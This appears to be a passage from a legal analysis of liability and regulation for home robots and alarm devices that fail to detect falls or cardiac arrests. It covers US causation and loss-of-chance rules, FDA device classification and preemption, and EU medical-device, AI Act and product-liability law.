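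The mortuary had returned the pendant wet, apparently after cleaning it, so a fault found later might not have existed when Aoki died. There was no autopsy and no known time of death, and the family's medical expert could say only that treatment within a reasonable time would have greatly improved her chances. Hawaii courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which sounds easier to satisfy than a strict test of whether she would have lived. Judge Gillmor still required evidence that Aoki would not have died if the device had worked. MobileHelp won on causation alone, and Gold (2023) observed in *No Evidence Medial Alert System Led to Woman's Death* that the ruling never mentioned a limitation clause.

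A robot could record much of the evidence that was missing in both cases. If it had a view of the room, its log might show when the woman collapsed, whether she moved or spoke afterwards, and when she stopped breathing. A family could use that record to prove what Theodore and the Aoki sisters could not, or a maker could use it to prove that the woman died within seconds. A maker is usually allowed to delete such records routinely, but a US court can penalise a company that destroys them once it expects a lawsuit.

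### A missed cardiac arrest and the lost chance

It is hard to prove that a missed call caused a death from cardiac arrest, because most people die even when someone witnesses the arrest. Shah and Sunshine give survival rates for Seattle and the surrounding county of 20% for witnessed arrests and 4% for unwitnessed ones. Suppose 100 people have an arrest alone at home, their robots all miss it, and 96 die. If the robots had worked as well as a human witness, 80 would have died, so the failures caused 16 of the 96 deaths, or about 17%.

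In an ordinary negligence or product liability case, the family must show that the victim would more likely than not have survived with a working device, meaning a probability above 50%. At 17%, all 96 families would lose if they relied on these averages, including the 16 whose relatives a working robot would have saved. With a 4% survival rate for missed arrests, a working robot would have to raise survival above 52% for an average case to meet this standard.

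The 17% is probably too high, which favors the families. It assumes that having a witness explains the whole gap between 4% and 20%, but people whose arrests go unwitnessed may differ in age or in how ill they were, for example. A human witness can also start chest compressions, while a robot on a table can only call someone and perhaps give instructions that nobody is there to follow. Even a properly working detector would miss some arrests. If it caught 69%, like Google's watch, the share of deaths that were avoidable would fall to about 12%.

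Other estimates lead to the same result. *Design of the DETECT project* cites an analysis in which early detection by sensors raised overall cardiac arrest survival by up to 2.5 times. If about 10% of patients survive now, that would raise survival to 25% and prevent 15 of every 90 deaths, again 17%. Edgar and colleagues put survival as high as 30% to 50% when someone witnesses the arrest and starts resuscitation promptly, but even 50% would leave the average family just short.

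Some US states accept a different rule, called loss of chance, which treats the reduced chance of survival as the injury. They apply it mostly in claims against doctors. Courts commonly subtract the patient's chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it, and award that share of the full damages. If a death would justify $1 million and the robot's failure reduced the chance of survival from 20% to 4%, the family would receive 16% of that, or $160,000. The table applies both rules to several versions of the example.

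| What went wrong | Survival with a working device | Survival as it happened | Share of deaths the device would have prevented | Award under the ordinary rule | Award for loss of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest missed, Seattle figures | 20% | 4% | 17% | $0 | $160,000 |
| Same, but a working detector catches only 69% of arrests | 15% | 4% | 12% | $0 | about $110,000 |
| Arrest missed, and a trained relative was close by | 50% | 4% | 48% | $0 | $460,000 |
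| Call made five minutes late | 20% | 12% to 14% | 7% to 9% | $0 | about $60,000 to $80,000 |

The last row uses Shah and Sunshine's estimate that each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by 7% to 10%. Claims over late calls are the weakest under either rule.

These figures are averages, but a court decides about one person. *Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was running alone. His Apple Watch detected the fall and alerted his family and the emergency services. Relatives reached him and began resuscitation within about six or seven minutes, and he recovered well. If the watch had missed his fall and he had died, his family could have proved that they were nearby and what they would have done. Such evidence could raise the probability that an alert would have saved the victim above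 50%, especially if the victim's heart rhythm was one that a defibrillator can correct.

Loss of chance should extend to alarm makers, the argument goes, because they sell a better chance of survival. The ordinary rule also gives them a poor incentive. In the example, the failures cause 16 deaths, worth $16 million at $1 million each, and the maker pays nothing. Under loss of chance it would pay the 96 families about $15.4 million, close to the harm it caused. But courts have been wary of extending the rule beyond medicine, where a doctor has accepted responsibility for a patient's treatment and expert evidence about odds is routine. If they applied it to every product, a family could claim for a 2% chance lost to a slow lift or a badly lit staircase. An alarm is easier to distinguish from these because its maker sells it specifically to improve the chance of survival, but few courts have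 had to decide whether that difference justifies extending the rule.

Aoki's daughters pleaded loss of chance, but it failed along with their other claims because they could not show that the pendant had malfunctioned. The doctrine relaxes what a family must prove about what would have happened to the patient. The family still has to prove that the device failed and that the patient was alive at a moment when help could have improved her odds.

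### Hours on the floor

Harm from a long wait on the floor is easier to prove, because the family doesn't have to show that the person would have lived. If Blair's pendant had detected her fall and an ambulance crew had reached her within an hour, she would have been spared about 23 hours on the floor.

Long waits on the floor after a fall are common. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, a study of people over 90, 15% of falls left the person on the floor for an hour or more, and 80% of those who fell were unable to get up without help at least once. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*, a review, lists the usual consequences as dehydration, low body temperature, skin damage, pain, and infections such as pneumonia. It also notes that the fall itself mostly causes only trivial injuries in these patients. This helps a claimant who has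 only a bruised hip from the fall but is then treated for dehydration and pressure sores, because her doctor can attribute them to the wait with some confidence.

Kidney damage is another example. A person who lies on a hard floor for hours can suffer muscle breakdown, which releases substances that injure the kidneys. Falls account for 57% of such muscle breakdown in older people, according to the review of injured older patients, and 69% of older people with the condition develop acute kidney injury in hospital. Blood tests can detect both the muscle breakdown and the kidney injury, so the family would have a dated medical record.

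Causation can still be disputed. Frail people are more likely to lie on the floor for a long time and more likely to catch pneumonia anyway, so a maker could argue that frailty caused both. Blair died of pneumonia and other complications that her son blamed on the fall, and Philips could have argued that an 83-year-old with a bad fall might have developed them even with prompt care. Damages may also be modest if the person recovers, and some states restrict what an estate can claim for suffering before death. In Nuckols's case, someone has to establish that she was alive and aware during those hours. The evidence could come from neighbours who heard her calling or from a robot's microphone log.

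### When federal approval blocks the claim

If the robot is a medical device, its maker may have another defence, preemption, under which US federal device law can block lawsuits under state law. Preemption was central to a case about ZOLL's LifeVest, a wearable defibrillator that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the patient. Debra Godelia left a Florida hospital with one in November 2013, after a ZOLL employee assured her that it would deliver a shock if it detected a heart event. According to the family's complaint, when she collapsed on 18 November, the vest sounded an alarm but did not shock her. Her husband did not touch her, because ZOLL had told the family not to. Her son called 911, then began resuscitation when he realised that no shock was coming. She died two days later.

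The LifeVest belongs to the highest-risk class of devices, which the FDA reviews individually before sale. For these devices, federal law bars state safety or effectiveness requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury verdict that the approved design was unsafe would impose such a requirement. Private citizens also cannot sue just to enforce FDA rules, because the statute reserves enforcement to the US government. That leaves a narrow set of claims, in which the company's conduct broke both a federal requirement and a duty it already owed the claimant under state law.

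The trial court found no such gap and dismissed every claim. In *Godelia v. Doe 1* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on six of the seven claims. The family blamed a manufacturing defect on breaches of FDA quality rules, some of which FDA inspectors had listed in a 2014 warning letter to ZOLL. Florida law separately requires manufacturers to take care in making, inspecting and testing their products, so both conditions were met. The appeals court noted, for example, that if ZOLL did not properly review complaints, a defect could have persisted long after the company should have known about it. The Eleventh Circuit repeated in a later case, brought by a Ms. Sharp, that its precedents allow such parallel claims.

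The claims about ZOLL's advertising survived for a different reason. If a company promises more than the FDA requires, the company, not Florida law, creates the extra obligation, so preemption doesn't apply. ZOLL had advertised "a 98 percent first treatment shock success rate", which, read literally, covers only patients who received a shock, and Godelia received none. Like Philips's 95%, the figure left out the failure that the buyer feared most. The family also alleged that ZOLL's staff had told her the rate for detecting an event and giving a shock was even higher.

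In August 2019 the trial judge in *Godelia et al v. ZOLL Services, LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sent the case to a jury. The family's expert said that bad soldering had let a cable come loose inside the vest, while ZOLL said the cable must have come loose after the collapse. The judge also allowed the jury to use a Florida rule under which jurors may presume that a product was defective when sold if it malfunctions in normal use. That rule could help a family who can't tell what went wrong inside a robot. It is a better fit for a robot that should have called for help and didn't than for one whose maker had disclosed that it misses three in ten cardiac arrests.

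ZOLL argued that Godelia could not have relied on its promises, because no other defibrillator suited her. The judge answered that without the vest, her family might have started resuscitation the moment she fell. A robot could leave someone worse off in the same way by telling relatives to stand back and wait for instructions.

The outcome of the Godelia case does not appear to be public. ZOLL won a trial over a different LifeVest death in the same federal district, where the jury took 45 minutes to clear it, according to Nelson Mullins (2023), the law firm that defended the company. Preemption still defeats some LifeVest claims. In September 2026 a Louisiana federal judge dismissed a couple's suit over unnecessary shocks because they had not tied their claims to breaches of federal requirements, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026) in *Louisiana Federal Judge Finds Claims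 Over Zoll LifeVest Preempted, Dismisses Suit*.

Most health-monitoring devices are never individually approved. The FDA clears many of them as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the US Supreme Court held that this comparison does not impose a particular design on the device, so a state-law claim that the design was unsafe usually doesn't conflict with any federal requirement. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Court protected the maker of an individually approved device from such a claim. The FDA had reviewed that device's design in detail, and the maker could not change it in ways that affected safety without permission. The maker of a cleared device may still have a partial defence where the FDA has written specific rules for that type of product, such as rules on testing or labelling.

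Device preemption doesn't protect the maker of a companion robot that isn't a medical device. That maker avoids the cost of FDA review but has to defend the whole design before a jury, while the maker of an individually approved pulse-detecting robot could get many design claims dismissed. Neither could use preemption to avoid liability for its own advertising. If the box promised a call for help within a minute and the robot took longer, the family could sue over the broken promise.

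## When the robot counts as a medical device

Two robots with the same camera and software can have a different legal status in the United States, because the FDA classifies a product by its intended use. Federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA judges that intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. If the terms of use say the robot is not a medical device, the FDA can weigh that statement against the other evidence.

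EU law relies more on what the maker writes. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose comes from its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. According to the regulation's preamble, software for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a medical device.

Suppose the maker of the robot in the opening example sells the same machine under four different sets of claims. The table gives the status the robot would probably have under each, inferred from the rules for similar products, not from decisions about a robot. The FDA has three classes, from I (lowest risk) to III, and the EU has four: I, IIa, IIb and III.

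| What the maker claims the robot does | Likely US status | Likely EU status |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and reminds her to take her pills | Not regulated as a device in practice | Not a medical device |
| Shows her pulse and breathing for wellness | General wellness product, if it gives no medical alerts | Not a medical device if the purpose really is lifestyle, otherwise class IIa |
| Detects a fall and alerts a monitoring centre | Class II, with no FDA review before sale (product code ILQ) | Depends on the claims: outside the rules, class I or class IIa |
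| Detects a lost pulse and calls an ambulance | Class II after FDA review, though a robot may first need a new classification | At least class IIb |

### Reminders and conversation

Neither regulator pays much attention to a robot that talks and reminds its owner about pills, but what the robot says in conversation is harder to classify. If the owner says that her chest feels tight and the AI model answers that it sounds like heartburn, the robot has offered something close to a diagnosis, however the maker labels it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the FDA's latest wellness guidance does not specifically address AI products and that questions remain about generative ones. A maker can reduce its exposure by having the robot decline to assess symptoms and offer to phone someone.

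### Pulse and breathing as wellness

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), reissued on 6 January, sets out current US policy on low-risk wellness products. A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk, which rules out implants, anything that pierces the skin, and technology, such as lasers, that could hurt someone without regulatory controls. The FDA does not examine whether qualifying products are devices. If they are, it does not enforce the duties that come with device status, including review before sale, manufacturing standards and injury reports. It adds that qualifying does not establish that a product is safe or works.

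In 2016, Congress excluded wellness software, but not hardware, from the definition of a medical device. A robot's camera and body may avoid device requirements only because the FDA chooses not to enforce them, and the agency can change that policy without a new law.

The January version added conditions for products that sense the body from outside, as a robot's camera would. Such a product can show pulse, blood pressure or similar values if it does not replace an authorised device and has no claims, functions or outputs that "prompt or guide specific clinical action". The maker must also validate any values that resemble those used in clinics. The FDA's examples include a portable product that monitors pulse during exercise and hiking, and a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. A robot that displayed its owner's resting pulse next to a note on her sleep would probably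 qualify too.

At an online event about the guidance, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said there are no specific requirements for validation. The maker's own testing can be enough, and the FDA may ask for a summary if the maker does not publish it. This standard is low, given that a relative might act on the readings.

The guidance allows a wellness product to tell users that seeing a health professional may help, but the message can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Deoras gave the example "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", which could be followed by a suggestion to see a doctor if the result was unexpected. He added that the notification should not use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal, which an alarm for stopped breathing does. The law firm Covington asks how a product could flag a reading outside the wellness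 range at all without implying that something is wrong.

An emergency call is even harder to fit within the exemption than a warning sound. Calling an ambulance is a specific clinical action in any ordinary sense of the words, and the FDA lists "alerting" among the medical purposes that take a product out of the wellness category. Alerting a relative is not disqualifying in itself, since the FDA does not treat an app that warns a family member about someone's unhealthy eating as a device. A maker could cite that example and argue that a call for help is closer to a smoke alarm than to medical care. But a relative who learns that his mother's pulse has stopped is being asked to get her emergency treatment, without the time to think that a warning about diet allows.

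A robot that tells the son his mother hasn't left her chair since eight in the morning is between these examples. It reports no pulse or breathing rate and names no illness, so its maker can reasonably argue that it falls outside device regulation. Samsung's system similarly reports a lack of activity at home.

Deoras also said that makers should consider who will use the product, and that measuring blood oxygen in infants may have nothing to do with maintaining a healthy lifestyle. The same reasoning could apply to a pulse display marketed to 85-year-olds with heart failure. He confirmed that a wellness product cannot both sense the body's vital values and refer to a disease, for example by promising to help people live well with high blood pressure. A maker that wants to avoid having its robot regulated as a device therefore has to choose between sensing a customer's pulse and advertising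 to her as a heart patient.

### The WHOOP dispute

The new conditions grew out of a dispute over a fitness wristband. WHOOP, a US company, added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that estimated wearers' blood pressure each day from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep. On 14 July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter for selling a medical device without authorisation (FDA, *WHOOP, Inc*, 2025).

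WHOOP argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the 2016 exclusion for wellness software covered it. The FDA answered that blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, regardless of what the company wrote. It cited WHOOP's reference to "medical-grade" insights and the design of the display, a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones. The FDA thought WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh what the product did by design, and it cited customers who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers didn't work.

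The FDA also argued that the feature was not low risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay treatment, which could lead to a stroke or heart attack. A robot that wrongly reports a normal pulse could cause the same kind of harm within minutes.

WHOOP kept selling the feature, and six months later the FDA changed its position. Under the January 2026 guidance, a wristband that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product if the maker validates the values and avoids medical claims. A WHOOP spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the company had changed the boundaries on its dial so that the feature would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically. The FDA closed the case in June 2026. In its letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency said that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", and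 that this does not apply to other WHOOP products or later changes.

Covington asks whether any measurement is still so tied to illness that a product reporting it can never be a wellness product, or whether the classification now depends only on the claims made about the product. A stopped pulse would be a good candidate for such a measurement, since detecting one has no obvious lifestyle use.

Robot makers should be careful about relying on WHOOP's success. Its wristband displayed a number the next morning and did not call anyone. When the FDA relaxed its view of blood pressure, it kept its limits on alerts and its position that a product's design can outweigh a disclaimer. A maker that programs its robot to phone an ambulance can hardly rely on a disclaimer in its terms to show that the robot has no medical purpose.

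### Falls and the rule for alert pendants

The FDA regulates fall-detecting pendants under a rule written for very different equipment. Its recall record lists Lifeline's AutoAlert pendant, for instance, under the product code ILQ, "powered communication system". Innolitics' *ILQ · System, Communication, Powered* reproduces the rule, which covers medical equipment for people who can't communicate normally because of a physical impairment. Its examples are a specialised typewriter, a reading machine and a screen that displays pictures and words. A neighbouring rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 890.3725*, covers systems that let patients control things around them, for example to answer the door or sound "an alarm for assistance".

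According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, ILQ products are class II and must meet the FDA's manufacturing standards, but their makers don't have to notify the agency before selling them. A company can therefore advertise a detection rate, as Philips did with its 95%, without first showing the FDA any evidence for it. Unlike buyers of Google's watch, buyers of these products have no published FDA review to consult.

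A robot may not fit this rule well. A healthy 84-year-old who buys one as a precaution can communicate normally until she collapses, although the same is true of many people who wear pendants. The exemption from notification also ends if a product's intended use differs from that of products already in the category, or if the product uses fundamentally different technology. A pendant senses the wearer's sudden movement, whereas a robot might use an AI model to detect falls in video. If the FDA considered that a fundamental difference, the maker would have to submit its tests before selling the robot.

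The maker might instead argue that the robot isn't a device because a fall is an accident, not a disease. The FDA could reply that the robot is meant to get medical help to an injured person, and that the agency already treats pendants with the same purpose as devices. A maker in doubt can ask the FDA for feedback before launch through a Pre-Submission.

In the EU, whether a home robot counts as a medical device depends on how its maker describes it. The Medical Device Regulation covers products for diagnosing or monitoring disease and injury, so a robot sold as a household alarm may fall outside it. If the maker promotes the same robot for monitoring falls in people with Parkinson's disease, it would be much harder to argue that the regulation doesn't apply.

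### A lost pulse and an ambulance

Google's watch feature is the closest regulated precedent for the fourth set of claims. The FDA regulates it under 21 CFR 870.2790, a rule written for software that looks for irregular heart rhythms in pulse signals. Under that rule, the FDA gave the feature its own product code, SDY, for software that detects a loss of pulse (FDA, *Product Classification*). Unlike a fall pendant, such software needs FDA clearance before sale.

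Fitbit obtained that clearance in a letter of 25 February (FDA, 2025) by showing that the feature was substantially equivalent to its own earlier software for detecting signs of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. Fitbit said the two had the same intended use, although the earlier software alerts the wearer to a possible heart condition and the new feature tries to call an ambulance. The FDA agreed, which makes the route easier for the next watch maker because it can now compare its product with Google's.

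The rule sets conditions called special controls. Innolitics lists them as clinical tests of the algorithm, checks of the software and its hazards, tests of signal quality, tests of whether people can use the product from its labelling alone, and a label that describes when the product may perform poorly. For the usability test, Fitbit gave a simulated version of the feature to 19 people from the general population, 16 of whom considered themselves intended users. A maker selling to people in their eighties would need to recruit people of that age, because they would have to cancel a false alarm in time.

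Google describes a much more modest product on the label than many buyers probably imagine. The watch is meant to raise an alert "opportunistically", when there is enough data. It is not meant to report every lost pulse, and "the absence of an alert is not intended to indicate" that nothing has happened. Google also states that the feature is not intended for people under 22 or those with a diagnosed high risk of sudden cardiac death, which would rule out many of a home robot's likely customers.

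Google's wording became more cautious over time. In August 2024, the instructions described the feature's purpose as "to connect users experiencing a loss of pulse with emergency services". By October 2025, the "opportunistic" wording had replaced that sentence. Both versions include the warning "Emergency services contact is NOT guaranteed."

A robot that monitors someone from across the room would not fit neatly under the rule for watches. The FDA has two other class II rules for cameras. One covers software that estimates pulse or breathing rate from video. The other, in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2786*, covers the camera and software together, which is closer to a robot with its own camera. Both rules describe a product that estimates a rate and is "not intended to independently direct therapy". Neither mentions detecting a stopped pulse or calling for help. Both concern video, so neither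 covers radar.

If no existing category fits, US law automatically puts a new device in class III, and the maker can ask the FDA to create a lower-risk category for it. The FDA granted such a request for the camera software in March 2021 and wrote the category into its regulations almost two years later (FDA, 2023). A robot that calls an ambulance when it can't find a pulse would probably end up in class II, as Google's watch did, but its maker would first have to produce tests that don't rely on a tourniquet around one arm. Class II would also give the maker much less protection from lawsuits than a class III approval.

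A robot that calls for help when it sees a collapse may need no FDA review, while one that calls because it can't detect a pulse almost certainly does. These rules could tempt a maker to build the second kind and describe it as the first. The FDA can look at the design as well as the description, but it would have to notice that they don't match.

### Europe's software rule

The EU sorts medical software into classes under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors processes in the body is also class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is class I. When more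 than one part of the rules applies, the software gets the strictest classification.

A lost pulse is clearly an immediate danger, so software that detects one belongs in at least class IIb. The argument for class III is that a false "all is well" could lead to the woman's death. The argument against it is that the robot only calls the ambulance, and the paramedics decide on treatment after examining her. However, the class under Rule 11 depends on the possible effect of the decision, and a strict certifier might see the decision whether to call as part of the diagnosis.

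A robot that reads breathing and pulse for wellness would be a class IIa medical device if its maker made medical claims for it, such as promising to spot the early signs of an infection. It would move to class IIb if the maker also promised to detect when breathing stops.

Google's feature was on sale in Europe before the FDA cleared it. The August 2024 instructions carry the medical device symbol and the CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules, but they don't give the device's class. Google now offers the feature in 11 EU countries.

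### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. An AI system in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs a check by an outside certifier, known as a notified body. Devices in class IIa and above need this check, so a robot that detects a lost pulse would be high-risk, while a class I fall alarm normally would not.

The Act separately lists AI for emergency services as high-risk, including systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls from people, dispatch first responders or set their priority, or triage patients in emergency care. This category seems aimed at dispatchers, whereas a robot that phones 112 requests an ambulance but doesn't decide whether to send one. A monitoring centre that used AI to rank incoming alarms and pass the urgent ones to an ambulance service would be closer to the category. So would a robot that decides by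 itself whether a collapsed woman needs an ambulance or only a call to her son, since that resembles triage.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the Spanish law firm Garrigues, it came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the original deadlines. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

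Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until the maker significantly changes their design. A robot vacuum with fixed software could stay exempt for its whole life. A companion robot whose maker replaces its AI model every few months might lose the exemption with the first major update.

A robot might still fall into the high-risk category even if its maker claims only a modest purpose for it. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that, under new European Commission guidance, a regulated product's AI can be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, even if its stated purpose would not make it so. This would matter only for a robot that belongs to a regulated product type and needs outside certification.

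For a high-risk system, the maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, test its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging. The maker must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which would address some of the evidence problems in the Nuckols and Aoki cases. Human oversight is harder to provide for a robot meant to act when its only user is unconscious. A staffed monitoring centre is the obvious way to provide it, though it adds a delay.

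### What makers promise and what they disclaim

Intuition Robotics sells ElliQ as a companion, and its terms say that the robot is not a medical device and does not call 911. ElliQ comes closest to being a medical device when it tells a chosen contact that the user is in pain. The robot passes on what she said and doesn't measure anything, so this feature is closer to the FDA's example of an app that informs a relative than to an alarm. The company's position is weakened by its claim that users trust ElliQ's recommendations. If ElliQ advised a user with chest pain to rest, the disclaimer would be poor evidence of the robot's intended use.

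Zeroth goes further by promoting its M1 humanoid with fall detection. Few people would want their falls detected unless someone then came to help, so the feature points to the third set of claims, regardless of the M1's terms. Because the M1 uses a general AI model for conversation, it also has the problem of unplanned medical advice.

Users of Hyodol, the South Korean doll, recognise the emergency themselves, and the doll only relays their message. Korean law governs the doll, but under the US rules it would fit the old category for communication systems better than the M1 does.

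When Google announced the FDA's clearance of Loss of Pulse Detection, it wrote that its watch had given people "peace of mind" and called the feature a great addition to its "potentially life-saving tools". Notes at the bottom of the same post state that the feature may miss some events and is not for people with existing heart conditions. A robot maker that wants the wellness exemption would have less room than Google for this contrast between promotion and stated limits, because the FDA expects a wellness product's advertising to stay within its stated purpose.

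### What device status requires

Medical device status brings duties before and after the sale. The table summarises them for a maker of a home alarm.

| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Clinical and usability tests for lost-pulse software, which the FDA reviews before sale; no FDA review for fall pendants | Clinical evaluation in every class; outside certification from class IIa up |
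| Quality system | Design controls, handling of faulty units and corrective action | A quality management system in every class |
| Labelling | Truthful labels; for lost-pulse software, also a summary of the clinical tests and the situations in which it may perform poorly | Instructions that tell users to report serious incidents to the maker and the authorities |
| Incident reports | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, within 30 days | Serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths within 10 |
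| Recalls | Report to the FDA within 10 working days if the correction reduces a health risk | Report to the authorities and a safety notice to users |

The quality rules would apply only if the robot counted as a medical device, and they would particularly affect software updates. In its letter to Fitbit, the FDA notes that a manufacturer must review, approve and document every change to a device's design, even if the change doesn't need a new clearance. Before sending customers an update that moved the robot from one version of Gemini to the next, a maker would have to check how the change affected the number of falls the robot missed.

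Incident reporting depends partly on what the maker claims the robot will do. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended, and the specifications include the claims on the label. If the maker claims only opportunistic alerts, one missed cardiac arrest isn't necessarily a malfunction. A maker that promised to detect every fall would have to treat every missed one as a potential malfunction. In either case, the maker must report a death if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed to it, but it first has to learn of the death, and a family that has read the label may not think to report it.

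The two US product codes also differ in how much detail the FDA receives about malfunctions. Makers of ILQ pendants may be able to report them in periodic summaries, but makers of lost-pulse software must report each one individually. An unusual cluster of missed calls would therefore be easier to spot in the FDA's records for the watch than for the pendant.

In the United States, a home robot that isn't a medical device is usually a consumer product regulated by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Companies must tell the commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard within 24 hours of learning of it. The commission has announced recalls of smoke alarms that failed to sound, and it could treat a companion robot with a broken emergency call the same way, but a manufacturer that never promised such a call would have little to report.

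## What product liability laws say about a safety product that fails

European Union countries must apply new rules on compensation for defective products from 9 December 2026. The rules are in the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. Both directives make a manufacturer liable for injury from a defective product even without proof of carelessness, but only the new one has a provision for products that exist to prevent harm. Each country must write the directive into its own law, so courts will apply 27 national versions.

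The new rules cover products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the national laws, notes that the original text gave a date one day later, which the EU corrected. A robot already in a customer's home stays under the 1985 rules, but an update might bring it under the new ones, because a product that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or changes its nature. Suppose a company sold a talking companion in 2025 and added fall detection in 2027. The robot's purpose would have changed, and its owner might stop wearing her alarm pendant, so a court would have to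 decide whether the update had increased the danger or changed its nature.

### What counts as part of the robot

Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on the robot or on the maker's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the robot uses another company's AI model to recognise falls, and a defect in the model makes the robot defective, the family can sue both companies. The model's developer has a defence if the problem lay in the robot's design. In Junca and Junca's tests of Gemini, one sentence in the testers' instructions caused many of the missed falls. If a robot maker had written that sentence, the maker alone would probably be liable for those misses.

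The directive also covers any "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One example in the preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the articles, is a health monitoring service that uses a product's sensors to track the user's health. Servers that analyse a robot's readings are therefore a component of the robot if the maker runs them or has agreed to their use.

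It is less clear whether the directive covers a staffed monitoring centre. The directive does not define "digital service", and it excludes services as such. The software that passes the alarm to the centre is probably covered, but an operator who gives the ambulance crew the wrong address, as in Veronica Barker's case, seems to be providing an ordinary human service. Her family would probably have to sue under national contract or negligence law.

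Internet access is not a related service either, because the preamble's drafters thought it unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable for someone else's network. But a product that relies on the internet and "fails to maintain safety in the event of a loss of connectivity" can be defective. This is a serious problem for the maker of a robot that can't call for help when the Wi-Fi drops and doesn't warn anyone. The maker could add a mobile connection as a backup, or at least have the robot announce loudly that it can't call anyone.

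The notes to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would treat internet access as a related service if the product depends on it and cannot stay safe without it. Read literally, this could make an internet provider liable alongside the robot maker, which the directive's preamble seems to rule out. A German court would probably follow the preamble.

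Under the EU directive, strict liability applies whether the maker sells the robot, lends it or supplies it to a public programme that hands it out free, as long as the maker is acting commercially. US law leaves open whether strict liability covers a robot that the maker only lends to subscribers, as Intuition Robotics does with ElliQ.

Liability for what the robot tells its owner is less certain, because the new directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a printed copy containing dangerously wrong health advice was not a defective product. A maker could cite that judgment if its robot wrongly told a woman that her chest pain was heartburn. Her family would answer that the robot's software produced the advice in response to her symptoms, and that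 the new directive covers harm from running software. The family seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

### When a missed emergency makes the robot defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the injured woman herself hoped for. It also concerns safety rather than usefulness, which, according to the notes to the German bill, separates product liability from the contract rules on goods that don't work. If a companion robot stops telling stories, its owner may be entitled to a refund, but the robot has not become unsafe.

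An alarm that fails to work is unsafe. Under the last of the nine factors in Article 7, if a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. A maker will therefore find it hard to argue that an alarm robot that failed to call for help was safe because it did not itself injure anyone.

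A failure does not automatically make a product defective, because the court has to weigh it with the other circumstances. A robot whose fall detection had never been switched on, like the recalled Lifeline pendants, would almost certainly be defective. The case is much less clear for a robot that missed one fall while its detector was working normally. Google's watch misses about three in ten simulated cardiac arrests when it works as designed, and treating every miss as a defect would probably keep it off the market. The court would have to decide what miss rate the public may expect, and the directive gives no figure.

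The words "very purpose" could also be hard to apply to a robot with several functions. They fit a wall-mounted device that only detects falls, but Zeroth's M1 humanoid does other things too, and a maker could argue that preventing harm is one feature among many. The German bill similarly refers to a product whose purpose lies precisely in preventing damage. The family could reply that the directive treats software as a product in its own right, so the fall-detection program's very purpose is to prevent harm even if the robot's is not. That reading would better protect users, because someone who has fallen depends on the alarm just as much if the machine also plays music. If the court rejected it, the family could still rely on the general test and the other factors.

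Two of those factors matter particularly for home robots. One is the specific needs of the product's intended users. A 20-second countdown for cancelling a false alarm may suit a 40-year-old runner but be too short for an 84-year-old with arthritis, and a spoken "Are you okay?" is a poor check on someone who is deaf. The other is how the maker presents the product, including its labels and instructions. An advertised detection rate of 95% would raise the level of safety that the public may expect.

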